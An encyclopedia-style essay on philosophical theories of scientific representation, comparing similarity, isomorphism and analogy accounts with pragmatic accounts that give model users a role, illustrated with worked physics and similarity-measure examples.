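# Pragmatic theories of scientific representation: how the users of a model help settle what it represents

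## What it means for a scientific model to represent something

Scientific representation is the relation between a scientific model and whatever the model is about. Scientists build models of atoms, black holes, populations, economies and pandemics, and much of what they know about these things comes from studying the models. Philosophers of science ask what connects an object on a bench, or a few lines of algebra, to another part of the world, so that a person can learn about that part by examining the model. They disagree about whether the connection depends only on what the model and the world are like or also on the people who use the model.

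James Watson used a model made of tin and cardboard to represent the structure of DNA. The angles between its pieces stood for the bonding angles in the molecule. Later measurements showed that these angles were slightly off, but they were close enough for Watson's purpose. Nobody took the model to imply that DNA contains tin. A passenger can use a printed map of an underground railway to work out where to change trains. Physicists describe a weight bouncing on a spring with the equation F = −kx, where x is the distance of the weight from its resting point, k is the stiffness of the spring, and F is the force that pulls the weight back. For a weight of mass m, the equation gives a period (the time one full bounce takes) of 2π√(m/k).

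Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, points out that the equation F = −kx applies equally to a pendulum with a small swing, to the free end of a beam fixed at one side, and to a molecule of two atoms. Even after someone decides that x is the displacement of a weight on a spring, the equation describes only an abstract weight on an abstract spring. An empirical claim needs a particular real spring, whose bounces somebody can time and compare with the calculated period. What makes the equation about that spring? Frigg (2006), in *Scientific Representation and the Semantic View of Theories*, calls this the "enigma of representation" and compares it with the puzzle of how viewers see a Paris boulevard in a flat surface covered with paint.

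A *model* is the thing that does the representing, whether an object, a drawing, a set of equations or a program. Mauricio Suárez, one of the main figures in the debate, calls it the "source". The *target* is the part of the world, or sometimes another model, that the model represents. It may be a particular thing, such as a certain ship, or a type, such as hydrogen atoms. A *user* is a person or community that builds, interprets or reasons with the model.

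### Representing and representing accurately

What makes a model represent its target is a different question from what makes it a good likeness. *Scientific Representation*, a short 2022 book by Nguyen and Frigg, separates the two with the case of a shipbuilder who has to choose an engine for an ocean liner. The builder drags a scale model through a towing tank, measures the resistance, and works out how much power the real ship will need. If the builder has no plans of the ship and uses an empty barrel instead, the barrel turns out to be a bad model when the ship comes into view, because its shape is wrong. But calling it a bad model of that ship makes sense only if the barrel represented the ship in the first place.

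Their other example has a little mathematics in it. A stunt planner wants a car to leap across a half-open drawbridge of length l whose two arms stand at an angle α. The planner imagines a sphere that leaves one sloping plane and lands on another, with no air and no force except gravity. The gap between the raised arms is l(1 − cos α) wide. A sphere that takes off at speed v and angle α travels a horizontal distance of v² sin 2α / g before it comes back to the same height, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Setting the two equal gives the lowest safe speed:

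v = √( g l (1 − cos α) / sin 2α )

Suppose the planner measures the angle of the arms wrongly and uses 20 degrees in the model when the arms on the bridge stand at 40. The formula then gives a speed about 37 per cent too low, and the car goes into the river. The model was dangerously inaccurate, but it was still a model of that jump, which is why the planner trusted it.

Somebody has to settle what a model represents before anyone can judge how accurate it is. Suárez illustrates this in *Scientific Representation*, a 2010 survey article, with a line drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge near Edinburgh. The drawing is quite accurate about the bridge's steel cantilevers, less accurate about the height of the track above the water, which changes with the tide, and hopelessly inaccurate about the shape of the river basin. If the same lines represented the forces on a telegraph wire, their accuracy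 might be different again.

Accuracy also comes in degrees and depends on what people want from a model. An error of five millimetres is negligible in an architect's model of a building but far too large in a model of a molecule. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the heavens gets the orbits wrong, but Nguyen and Frigg note that it gives the planets' positions in the night sky well enough to remain useful to navigators and surveyors. It is therefore fairly uncontroversial that purposes matter to accuracy. The dispute is over whether they also matter to what a model represents in the first place.

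Callender and Cohen, in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, complain that many writers on models shift between the two questions without distinguishing them, and that critics then fault an author for not answering a question the author never asked. The complaint is fair, and it affects how to read some of the best-known positions.

### What an account has to explain

Models are useful because people can draw conclusions about a target by studying its model. This is usually called *surrogate reasoning*, after Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*. The shipbuilder in the towing tank reasons in this way, and so does a passenger with a railway map. What people can learn from a model depends on the model's own properties, which is not how words work. Nobody finds out anything about atoms by counting the letters in "atom" or looking up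 its place in the dictionary, and a translator can swap the word for another without loss, as Frigg and Nguyen (2017) observe in *Models and Representation*. On Swoyer's explanation, surrogate reasoning works because the representation and the thing it depicts share a common structure. Many later authors kept the term without the explanation, and it now names something that every account of representation has to make sense of. The conclusions need not be true, since the stunt planner reasoned properly from model to bridge and still got a false answer.

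Surrogate reasoning also happens outside science, for example with weather maps and speed-camera photographs, so an account that explains it for models will probably cover these as well. Most authors in the debate accept this, and several use models and portraits interchangeably as examples.

Another test of an account of representation is *directionality*. A photograph may represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing, but the wing does not represent the photograph. Nelson Goodman, who wrote mainly about art, made this point about representation in general, and philosophers of science have adopted it. Nguyen and Frigg allow that two things might represent each other in special cases, and require only that an account not make representation always run both ways.

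An account must also allow for *misrepresentation*, which means representing a target inaccurately, as opposed to not representing it. Very few scientific models would represent anything if a false assumption were enough to prevent it. J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model gets the distribution of charge inside the atom wrong, but it is still a model of the atom. Some misrepresentations are mistakes, and others are deliberate. As an example of the deliberate kind, Callender and Cohen mention the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics. Biologists who use it knowingly treat a finite population of rabbits as infinitely large so that they can ignore chance fluctuations in gene frequencies.

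Some models are *targetless*, meaning that their supposed targets do not exist. Physicists once built models of the ether, a medium that they wrongly believed carried light through space. Other targetless models are made by people who know the target does not exist. Population biologists study imaginary species with four sexes to see how such a population would develop, and naval architects design ships that are never built. It is less settled what an account of representation must say about these models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), an account should help us understand how they work, but it need not count them as representations in the same sense as other models. Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, goes further and sees no difference in kind between representing a real thing and representing a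 fictional one. Anyone who thinks a model must denote its target, as a name denotes its bearer, has to reject this view, since a model cannot denote something that does not exist.

Ether models are awkward to classify. Frigg's 2006 paper lists them among misrepresentations that are plain mistakes, while Frigg and Nguyen (2017) put them with the models that lack a target. Both descriptions seem defensible, because an ether model has a real target and gets it wrong if it is a model of how light travels, but has no target if it is a model of the ether. Which description fits seems to depend on what people were using the model for, and an account that gives users no role would need some other basis for choosing between them.

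These requirements are hard to satisfy together. A close tie between model and target would explain why surrogate reasoning works, since findings about the model would carry over to the target. But a looser tie makes it easier to allow for models that misrepresent their targets or have no target at all. Much of the disagreement between the accounts comes from this tension.

### Where the debate came from

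The question grew out of a change in how philosophers thought about scientific theories. On the older "syntactic" view, a theory was a set of axioms in a logical language, and rules of correspondence defined each theoretical term, such as "mass", by way of observations. Philosophers therefore needed no further account of how theories connect to the world. From the 1960s Patrick Suppes and others developed the "semantic view", on which a theory is a family of models. A toy aeroplane is neither true nor false, and the same seems to hold for many models in physics, so philosophers could no longer explain how a model relates to the world by calling it true. They appealed instead to similarity (model and target share features) or isomorphism (their parts pair off one to one and stand in matching relations). For a long time representation remained a side issue. Frigg remarks that defenders of the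 semantic view had not explicitly offered it as an account of representation, although they talked about representation constantly. That changed around 2000, when representation became a topic in its own right, because philosophers had begun to study in detail how scientists build and use models and kept finding that use mattered. R. I. G. Hughes published an account of how models represent in 1997, and Suárez (2002), in *The Pragmatics of Scientific Representation*, argued directly against reducing representation to isomorphism or similarity.

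### Two-place and pragmatic accounts

Theories of scientific representation divide mainly over how many things the relation involves. On a *two-place account*, whether a model represents a target depends only on facts about the model and the target, such as whether they are similar. On a *pragmatic account*, it also depends on the model's users and their purposes, so the relation includes them too. This idea has a precursor in the work of the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that a sign, its object and someone's interpretation of the sign form a three-way relation that can't be reduced to two-way relations. Among recent versions, Giere's starts from scientists who use models for particular purposes, and Suárez's combines a model's direction towards its target with its capacity to support inferences.

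In an example of Suárez's, a spiral staircase can represent the mechanics of a spring or the structure of DNA. The staircase, springs and DNA all stay the same, and the pragmatic explanation is that different people use the staircase differently. A defender of a two-place account must either find the difference in the objects themselves or say that the staircase represents both all along, whether or not anyone has noticed. But the two-place account readily explains surrogate reasoning, because if the model matches the target, people can learn about the target from it regardless of their intentions. A defender of the pragmatic account still has to explain why a shipbuilder learns more from a scale model than from a barrel, when the builder may intend either to represent the ship.

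In *Scientific Representation*, Suárez (2003) set out to refute theories on which scientists' purposes are inessential to representation. Neither of the philosophers usually associated with such theories, Bas van Fraassen for isomorphism and Ronald Giere for similarity, fits that description well. Giere stated explicitly in 2004 that a model does not represent something because it is similar to it; scientists do the representing, and similarity is one thing they exploit. Even in 1988, he held that scientists specify the respects and degrees in which a model is supposed to resemble its target.

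Van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) used isomorphism to say when a theory is adequate to the observable phenomena. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* reports that readers have commonly found an isomorphism account of representation in the book. But adequacy is a standard of success, so van Fraassen may have been addressing something closer to the accuracy question, and Callender and Cohen doubt that he was ever answering the question on which Suárez criticises him. In *Representation* (2006), van Fraassen offers a "mea culpa" for having written as if concrete phenomena could simply be isomorphic to abstract structures. He adds that two-place relations between structure and phenomenon are of no use by themselves, because we only abstract them from a three-place relation in which someone uses something to represent something.

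Suárez, in *Deflationary Representation, Inference, and Practice*, later granted that both men's views were subtler than people had supposed. The bare two-place accounts are still worth examining because, as he notes in the same paper, several philosophers do try to analyse representation as a match. Christopher Pincock appeals to isomorphism, Michael Weisberg to similarity, and Andreas Bartels and Steven French to weaker kinds of structural mapping. Frigg thinks that weakening the mapping brings technical advantages but does not solve the simple version's serious difficulties.

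## Similarity, isomorphism and analogy as accounts of representation

The main appeal of two-place accounts is that a real match between model and target, such as the shape that the scale model shares with the liner, would explain surrogate reasoning. Philosophers have described this match mainly as similarity, isomorphism or analogy. Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, groups similarity and isomorphism together as "informational" views because both emphasise objective relations between a representation and its target. Analogy seems to fit there too, although the main work on it, by the philosopher Mary Hesse, was more about how scientists arrive at hypotheses than about what makes a model represent.

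### Similarity

On the simplest similarity account, a model represents whatever it is similar to. If similarity consists in shared properties, the account explains how people learn from models, because any shared property that scientists find in the model is also in the target. But any two things are similar in some way, and no model is similar to its target in every way, so the account needs a restriction. In Giere's early version, scientists must state the respects and degrees of the similarity. In his example, reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the positions and velocities of the earth and the moon are "very close" to those of two particles in a Newtonian model with an inverse-square force. The respects are position and velocity, and the degree is "very close". An astronomer who calculates the second particle's position next month can expect the moon to be near that position,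 but can't learn the moon's colour from the model.

"Very close" is clear enough for positions, which astronomers can measure in kilometres. But many models match their targets in some features and not in others, and it is not obvious how to combine these into an overall similarity. The psychologist Amos Tversky worked on this problem for similarity in general in *Features of Similarity* (1977). Most theories at the time treated objects as points in a space and similarity as nearness. Tversky thought this suited colours, which vary along a few dimensions, better than faces or countries, which people compare by many separate features.

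Distance is also the same in both directions, whereas judged similarity often changes with the order of comparison. When Tversky asked 69 Israeli students which phrase they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Two more groups of 77 rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. Their ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

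Tversky therefore compared sets of features. If M is the set of a model's features and T the set of its target's, one of his measures, the *ratio model*, gives their similarity as

S(m, t) = f(M ∩ T) / [ f(M ∩ T) + α f(M − T) + β f(T − M) ]

Here M ∩ T contains the features that the model and the target share, M − T those that only the model has, and T − M those that only the target has. The function f measures how much a set of features matters, and in the simplest case it counts them. The weights α and β determine how much unshared features lower the score, which runs from 0 to 1.

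Suppose a model and its target share six features, the model has two others, and the target has four others. If the weights on the two sets of unshared features are both 1, the similarity is 6/(6 + 2 + 4) = 0.5. If β, the weight on the target's unshared features, is 0 instead, the similarity rises to 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. Swapping model and target while keeping these weights gives 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6, because the target's four unshared features now count and the model's two do not. Swapping makes no difference when the weights are equal.

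The 0.75 is the share of the model's features that the target also has, while the 0.6 is the share of the target's features that the model captures. A map of an underground railway would score very low on the second measure because it leaves out nearly everything about the railway, but this doesn't matter to passengers. The modeller chooses which number to use by setting the weights, and nothing in the model or the target determines that choice.

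Counting features predicts people's judgments of similarity fairly well. In another of Tversky's studies, 48 people rated the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, from buses to sleds, and 40 others listed each vehicle's features. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of shared features and at −0.36 with the number of unshared ones. However, a theory of models needs more than evidence about how people judge similarity.

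Weisberg's *Getting Serious About Similarity* (2012) adapts the measure to models, using the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation as an example. Schelling put dimes and nickels on a chessboard to stand for people of two groups. Each person wants at least 30 per cent of their neighbours to belong to their own group, and moves to the nearest empty square if fewer do. In a computer version with 2,000 people on a 51-by-51 grid, a random arrangement settled into segregated clusters after 14 steps. Mild preferences might therefore be enough to produce the kind of segregation Weisberg sees in Philadelphia.

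Weisberg sorts features into *attributes*, such as the clusters, and *mechanisms*, such as the preferences and the rule for moving. Philadelphia has the clusters, but its residents almost certainly do not all have the same simple preference, and its streets are not a perfect grid. With a and m as subscripts for attributes and mechanisms, and bars for the number of features in a set, the version with equal weights is

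S(m, t) = ( |Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₘ ∩ Tₘ| ) / ( |Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₘ ∩ Tₘ| + |Mₐ − Tₐ| + |Mₘ − Tₘ| + |Tₐ − Mₐ| + |Tₘ − Mₘ| )

Scientists can then weight each term, and each feature, to suit their purpose. Someone who wants a complete and exact model will keep all the terms. Schelling wanted what Weisberg calls a "how-possibly" explanation, which only has to show that some plausible mechanism could produce the pattern. For that purpose mechanisms drop out of the formula, and so do attributes that only the target has:

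|Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| / ( |Mₐ ∩ Tₐ| + |Mₐ − Tₐ| )

If the six shared features in the earlier case are five attributes and one mechanism, and the two features found only in the model are one of each, the model scores 5/6, or about 0.83, on the how-possibly measure. Its score with equal weights is still 0.5. The how-possibly measure is lenient, since a model with just one attribute would get a perfect score if the target shared it.

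Background theory may settle which features deserve the most weight. Weisberg admits that in much of biology and social science, theory is too undeveloped to do this, and that scientists can then reasonably disagree. More often, a scientific community shares unwritten assumptions about the weights. Changing the list of features can also make a model more or less similar to its target, even though neither has changed. Weisberg accepts this and says that similarity, on his account, depends partly on the modeller's intentions. This makes it hard to call similarity a two-place relation between model and target. But once a scientist has fixed the features and weights, the similarity score depends only on the model and the target.

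Weisberg's similarity measure seems better at assessing accuracy than at explaining representation. Scientists can use it to say that a model has improved, which Weisberg counts as an advantage over isomorphism, since two structures are either isomorphic or not. But the formula has no threshold at which a model begins to represent its target.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that measures like Weisberg's also have trouble with features that are alike but not identical. A red telephone box and a red London bus, for example, are alike in colour even if they are not exactly the same shade. One way round this is to describe features more coarsely. Watson's model of DNA does not have exactly the right bonding angles, but the model and the molecule share the feature of having angles within a certain range, though someone still has to decide how wide that range should be. Weisberg's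 account allows for coarser descriptions, since "oscillation" and "oscillation with amplitude A" can both be features.

### Isomorphism

Two things are isomorphic when their parts are related in the same pattern, whatever their other properties. A *structure*, in the mathematical sense most of these authors use, is a set of objects together with some relations among them. The objects can be anything, and a relation is treated as a list of the objects between which it holds. An *isomorphism* pairs each object in one structure with exactly one object in another, with none left over in either, and pairs the structures' relations in the same way. A relation must hold between objects in the first structure exactly when its partner holds between the paired objects in the second.

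Three weights, a, b and c, have masses of 1, 2 and 5 kilograms. The relation "heavier than" holds for the pairs (b, a), (c, a) and (c, b). Among the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the relation "greater than" holds for (2, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 2). If a is paired with 1, b with 2 and c with 3, the two lists match, so the structures are isomorphic. Someone who knows this can infer from 3 being greater than 1 that c is heavier than a, without putting them on a balance. None of the other five one-to-one pairings would work. Pairing a with 2 and b with 1, for instance, fails because b is heavier than a but 1 is not greater than 2.

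A fourth weight would break the match because it would have no partner. Replacing c with another 2-kilogram weight would also break it, since "heavier than" would then hold for only two pairs, while "greater than" holds for three. The match also depends on which relations the structures include. If they include addition as well as order, they are no longer isomorphic, because 1 and 2 add up to 3 but weights of 1 and 2 kilograms do not balance one of 5. Matching only the order of the weights therefore does not justify reasoning about their sums.

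Because isomorphism is such a strict requirement, anything true of the relations in one structure is also true of the corresponding relations in any structure isomorphic to it, including things nobody has thought of yet. Similarity doesn't guarantee this, because similar things can still differ in some features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another advantage of isomorphism. If mathematics is the study of structures, as some philosophers hold, and physical systems have structures too, it is less puzzling that equations are so useful in science.

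French (2003), in *A Model-Theoretic Account of Representation*, extends isomorphism from mathematical models to paintings, drawing on the philosopher Malcolm Budd. On Budd's account, viewers see the structure of a painted surface as isomorphic to that of their visual field, which is the scene as it looks from one place, with distances removed. The stretched skull across the foreground of Holbein's *The Ambassadors* looks like a skull only from one side of the picture. The points of paint correspond one-to-one with the points of a skull in the visual field, but viewers see this only from that position. Since Budd requires viewers to perceive the isomorphism, his account gives them a role that a strict two-place account would not.

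### Looser mappings

Few scientific models match their targets exactly, so several philosophers have looked for a weaker mapping. Andreas Bartels and others prefer *homomorphism*, which preserves relations in one direction and may map several objects to the same partner or leave some possible partners unused. It is meant to remove the requirement that a model be as detailed as its target. If objects b and c both weigh 2 kilograms, both can be mapped to the number 2, much as economists may use one household to represent millions.

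An *embedding* is an isomorphism between one structure and part of another. For example, three weights can be embedded in the numbers from 1 to 10, leaving seven numbers unused. Van Fraassen used embeddings because a theory's model may describe things that nobody can observe, so measurements need to match only part of it. Embeddings and homomorphisms also need not run both ways, so they look more promising than isomorphism for explaining the direction of representation.

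French and several collaborators favour *partial isomorphism*, which is for targets that scientists only partly understand. A *partial relation* divides the possible cases into those where it holds, those where it fails, and those that are still open. A partial isomorphism pairs the objects one to one, so that each relation holds where its partner holds and fails where its partner fails. If nothing is open, this is ordinary isomorphism. Suppose a model pairs objects b and c with the numbers 2 and 3, and "heavier than" with "greater than". If nobody has compared the weights of b and c, the question of which is heavier is open, so the question of which number is greater must stay open too. A modeller who knows that 3 is greater than 2 may not use that fact to draw a conclusion about the weights.

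French applies the idea to Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which is inconsistent. The model uses classical mechanics for an electron in one of its permitted states and quantum theory for its jumps between them. An electron in the lowest state is supposed to be stable, although classical physics implies it should radiate energy and spiral into the nucleus. French suggests treating the relations that involve these states as open, because physicists at the time understood the states poorly or not at all. This seems to describe incomplete knowledge well, but it less obviously describes deliberate distortions, such as treating the sun as a perfect sphere, where scientists already know that the match fails.

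Loosening the mapping makes surrogate reasoning less reliable. Suppose again that b and c both weigh 2 kilograms, but that someone assigns 1 to a, 2 to b and 3 to c. This is still a homomorphism from weights to numbers, because whenever one weight is heavier than another, its number is greater. But c is not heavier than b, even though 3 is greater than 2, so reasoning back from numbers to weights leads to a false conclusion. The only safe inference is that a weight is not heavier than another if its number is not greater.

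Swoyer's account of surrogate reasoning appeals to structure shared by the representation and its target, but it does not require a mapping that preserves every relation in both directions. Some relations carry over from the target to the representation, and some carry back. Only those that carry back allow someone to start from a fact about the model and reach a positive conclusion about the target. A user therefore needs to know which relations carry back, as well as that some mapping exists. Swoyer also intended the account to cover several kinds of mental representation and the way mathematicians reduce numbers to sets.

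### Analogy

Hesse's work on analogy in the 1960s already included the idea of leaving some questions open. In a standard example, physicists picture a gas as a box of billiard balls. The *positive analogy* consists of what the balls and the gas molecules are known to have in common, such as having mass and velocity and bouncing off the walls. The *negative analogy* consists of known differences, such as the balls' colours and painted numbers. The *neutral analogy* consists of the balls' properties that physicists have not yet been able to place in either group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced this terminology in 1921.

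The neutral analogy drives research because it suggests new things to look for in the target, whereas scientists already know about the positive analogy and have ruled out the negative one. CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models* quotes Hesse as saying that a main function of an analogy is to "suggest extensions of the theory by considering extensions of the analogy". Analogies can do this because people know more about the model than about the theory's subject.

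Benjamin Franklin reasoned in this way in 1749, when he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in the laboratory, including the colour of its light, its crooked path and the fact that metals conduct it. Pointed metal rods attracted the fluid, but nobody knew whether they would attract lightning. Franklin thought it probable and added, "Let the experiment be made." Other neutral analogies have failed. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks, and searched the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns a vibrating fork would produce. The analogy gave them something definite to look for, but it also narrowed their search. Quantum mechanics later gave an entirely different explanation of atomic spectra.

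Negative analogies may be more useful than Hesse allowed. *The Technology of Analogical Models* discusses the economist Irving Fisher, who used analogies to build models of the monetary system in a 1911 book, and argues that Hesse's account omits the role of negative properties in such work.

Hesse also distinguished *material* from *formal* analogy. Sound and light are materially analogous, because people noticed the likeness between echoes and reflections long before anyone had a detailed theory of either. Two systems are formally analogous if the same formal theory applies to both. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described something close to formal analogy when he defined a physical analogy as a "partial similarity between the laws of one science and those of another" (quoted in Howard 2012, *Maxwell, Hertz, and Boltzmann on Models*).

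Electric current and water in a pipe are a simple example. By Ohm's law, the voltage difference along a wire is Δv = iR, where i is the current and R is the wire's resistance. By Poiseuille's law, the pressure difference along a pipe is Δp = qk, where q is the flow rate and k is a constant for that pipe. The two equations have the same form, so a solution to a problem about one system also solves the corresponding problem about the other.

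A shared logical form is not always enough to support an inference by analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too, even though the formal analogy is perfect.

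To solve this problem, Hesse looked at connections within each system as well as similarities between the two. She required that the property someone hopes to find in the target be causally related, in the model, to properties the two are known to share. The swans' colour has no such connection to anything about line segments. She also required some observable similarity, and ruled out an analogy if an essential property of the model was known to be missing from the target. By this standard, the flow of fluids became unacceptable as an analogy for the conduction of heat when scientists found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

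The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on analogy considers these conditions an advance but too strict. Franklin's argument was reasonable even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve shared properties and the attraction of pointed rods. Mathematicians also draw analogies between rectangles and boxes that involve neither observable likeness nor causation. Still, the causal condition seems right for many physical models, since it explains why a long list of similarities may support a conclusion less well than a short list of relevant ones.

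### Which properties may count

On all three views, facts about the model and the target determine whether they match, and the match explains why conclusions about the model carry over to the target. The views differ over what belongs in the comparison. A similarity account may include any property, so it can count shared structure as one kind of similarity. An isomorphism account includes only relations among parts, not what the parts are like. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, is close to this view, defining analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. Hesse also wanted observable likeness and causal connections.

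Giere's example of water in a pipe shows the difference. Scientists often model the water as a continuous fluid, although it is really a collection of molecules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to explain why Giere preferred similarity, because the model behaves like water but does not have its structure. A defender of isomorphism could answer that the relations among pressure, speed and the width of the pipe may still match, and that the molecules were never part of the structure to be compared. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on a choice of relations, much as Weisberg's score depends on a choice of features. With the wire and the pipe, the two laws give a defender of isomorphism all the match that is needed. Someone comparing features could count the flow in both as a similarity, or the water in only one as a difference. Hesse would also ask whether people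 could notice any likeness between the two without the equations.

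## Why a match between model and target may not be enough

Identical twins match very closely, but neither represents the other. In 2003 Suárez gave five arguments against two deliberately simple positions: that a model represents a target if and only if the two are similar, and that it does so if and only if their structures are isomorphic. On both positions, a match is necessary for representation and also sufficient. The arguments vary in strength, and they do not all count against the same claim.

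### Means and constituents

Suárez distinguishes the *means* of a representation from its *constituent*. The means is the relation between model and target that someone uses to draw conclusions about the target. The constituent is the relation, if there is one, that is necessary and sufficient for the model to represent the target.

An engineer can measure the line drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge, work out the ratio of the bridge's length to its height, and use the real length to calculate the real height. The means is then the proportions that the drawing and the bridge share. Someone who used the colour of the ink as a guide to the colour of the girders would be using a different and much worse means. The drawing represents the bridge in both cases, and did so before anyone measured it, so it is hard to see how either relation could make it a drawing of the bridge.

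In his 2010 survey, Suárez adds that the means can change between occasions, even for the same model and target, whereas the constituents would have to be the same for every model and target. He also allows the constituents to involve more than the model and the target, so a pragmatic account could in principle supply them too.

The distinction lets Suárez agree that scientists use similarity and isomorphism all the time while denying that either constitutes representation. It is not perfectly sharp. For example, Suárez lists stipulation and truth among the common means, but stipulating seems to be something people do, not a relation they find between two things and reason with.

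### The argument from variety

Of Suárez's arguments, only the argument from variety is about means, the relations scientists use to reason from a model to a target. He thinks scientists do not always rely on the same kind of match, as they would if a single kind explained how models work. Engineers who use a scale model of a bridge rely on similarities between two physical objects. When they use a drawing, they rely on its geometry, which he thinks isomorphism describes better. Physicists use the quantum state diffusion equation to represent a particle whose position is being measured, although the written symbols look nothing like a particle.

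A defender of similarity can reply that the geometry of the drawing is itself a similarity, as Chakravartty points out and Suárez accepts. In response to the example of the equation, Chakravartty says the critic is considering only the ink marks on the page. People who have learned the mathematics understand the symbols as describing paths through a space of possible states, and these paths do share features with the particle's behaviour.

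The argument from variety therefore seems to work against anyone who thinks scientists always rely on isomorphism, but not against someone with a broad notion of similarity. Calling both the scale model and the equation "similar" to their targets, however, does not explain why the engineer measures one and the physicist solves the other. Even if the argument succeeded completely, it would not settle what constitutes representation, because people might use many different relations while a single one made all their models representations.

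### The logical argument

Goodman first used the logical argument against the idea that pictures represent by resembling things. Resemblance is *reflexive* (everything resembles itself) and *symmetric* (if one thing resembles another, the second also resembles the first). Representation is neither. Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X represents the Pope, but it does not represent itself, and the Pope does not represent it.

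Isomorphism is transitive as well as reflexive and symmetric, so if A is isomorphic to B and B to C, then A is isomorphic to C. Representation is not transitive. A drawing can represent the Forth Rail Bridge, and the bridge can be an emblem of Edinburgh, but Suárez notes that this does not make the drawing an emblem of the city.

Replacing the relation with one that need not be symmetric solves only part of the problem. Tversky's measure can score the similarity of A to B differently from that of B to A, and there can be a homomorphism from one structure to another without one in the opposite direction. But everything still gets a perfect score when compared with itself, and every structure has a homomorphism to itself, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the problem with reflexivity remains.

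French suggests that to model a phenomenon is to model it *as* something. Physicists who model a gas as a collection of billiard balls are not also modelling billiard balls as a gas. This gives representation a direction, but the direction appears to depend on the physicists. Anyone who wants it to come from the model and the target alone would have to explain the "as" without mentioning the modellers.

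### Misrepresentation

Suárez's third argument concerns two kinds of error. One is *mistargeting*, which means taking a model to represent something other than its target. Suppose a man looks like Innocent X, and a gallery visitor takes Velázquez's painting for a portrait of this man. The visitor is mistaken, but if similarity were enough for representation, the painting would represent the man and the visitor would be right.

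A model can also misrepresent its target by being inaccurate. The bare isomorphism account does not allow for this, since a model that gets its target's structure slightly wrong is not isomorphic to it and so would not represent it at all. The similarity account allows for some inaccuracy. A model of a block sliding on a frictionless plane leaves out a property of real planes but shares others with them. Suárez objects that most inaccuracy in science is quantitative. Newtonian mechanics predicts planetary positions that differ slightly from the observed ones, and scientists want to know how large the difference is, which a list of shared properties does not show.

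This objection seems answerable. Chakravartty treats two planets with nearly equal masses as sharing the property of having a mass within some margin δ of a value m. In the same way, a predicted and an observed position can both lie within a stated distance of some point. The right margin depends on what people need, since a navigator can accept a wider one than a physicist testing the theory of relativity. Defenders of similarity can easily accept this if they let purposes into the account, but not if they hold the view Suárez set out to refute, which keeps purposes out.

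Chakravartty compares structuralists who claim isomorphism to scientific realists, who call our best theories true while knowing that most of them are strictly false. The realists mean that the theories are approximately true, and structuralists can likewise mean that a model is approximately isomorphic to its target. Chakravartty grants that someone still has to explain what "approximately" means here.

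Several structuralists have tried to accommodate misrepresentation by weakening the mapping between model and target. Andreas Bartels, for example, argued that a suitably weakened homomorphism can do this. In *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism* (2016), Pero and Suárez reply that his weakened version is not a structure-preserving mapping at all. They also test the mappings against three typical kinds of inaccuracy, defined using the billiard-ball model of a gas, and find that each mapping fails to accommodate at least one of them. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who makes representation depend on a mapping. It matters less if the mapping is only a standard of accuracy, because an inaccurate model is supposed to fall short of that standard.

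### Matching is not sufficient

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not intend to draw anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam held that the trail does not represent Churchill, although a passer-by might take it as a picture of him. The same entry gives a similar example from the history of science for isomorphism, or shared structure. Mathematicians studied non-Euclidean geometries long before Einstein used them to describe space and time. If sharing a structure with something were enough to represent it, the nineteenth-century mathematician Bernhard Riemann would have discovered general relativity.

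Models in physics raise the problem in a more practical form, because quite different systems often have the same mathematics. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys the equation

m x″ + k x = 0

where x is the weight's distance from its resting point and x″ is its acceleration. This is the law F = −kx combined with Newton's rule that force equals mass times acceleration. Now take an electrical circuit that consists of a coil with inductance L and a capacitor with capacitance C, and ignore its resistance. The charge q on the capacitor obeys

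L q″ + q/C = 0

because the voltages across the two components must add up to zero. Each quantity in one system has a partner in the other.

| Weight on a spring | Circuit |
|---|---|
| position, x | charge, q |
| velocity, x′ | current, q′ |
| mass, m | inductance, L |
| stiffness, k | 1/C |
| energy of motion, ½m(x′)² | energy in the coil, ½L(q′)² |
| energy in the spring, ½kx² | energy in the capacitor, q²/2C |

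Suppose the weight has a mass of 2 kilograms, the spring a stiffness of 8 newtons per metre, the coil an inductance of 2 henries, and the capacitor a capacitance of 0.125 farads. Dividing the first equation by m gives x″ + 4x = 0, and dividing the second by L gives q″ + 4q = 0. Both systems oscillate with a period of π seconds. If someone pulls the weight 0.1 metres from its resting point and lets go, a quarter of a period later it passes through the resting point at 0.2 metres per second. If the capacitor starts with a charge of 0.1 coulombs and no current flows, a quarter of a period later the capacitor is empty and the current is 0.2 amperes.

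This is an isomorphism in the strict sense. The objects in one structure are the possible states of the weight, each a position and a velocity, and those in the other are the possible states of the circuit, each a charge and a current. For any t, the relation "is followed t seconds later by" holds between two states of the weight exactly when it holds between the paired states of the circuit.

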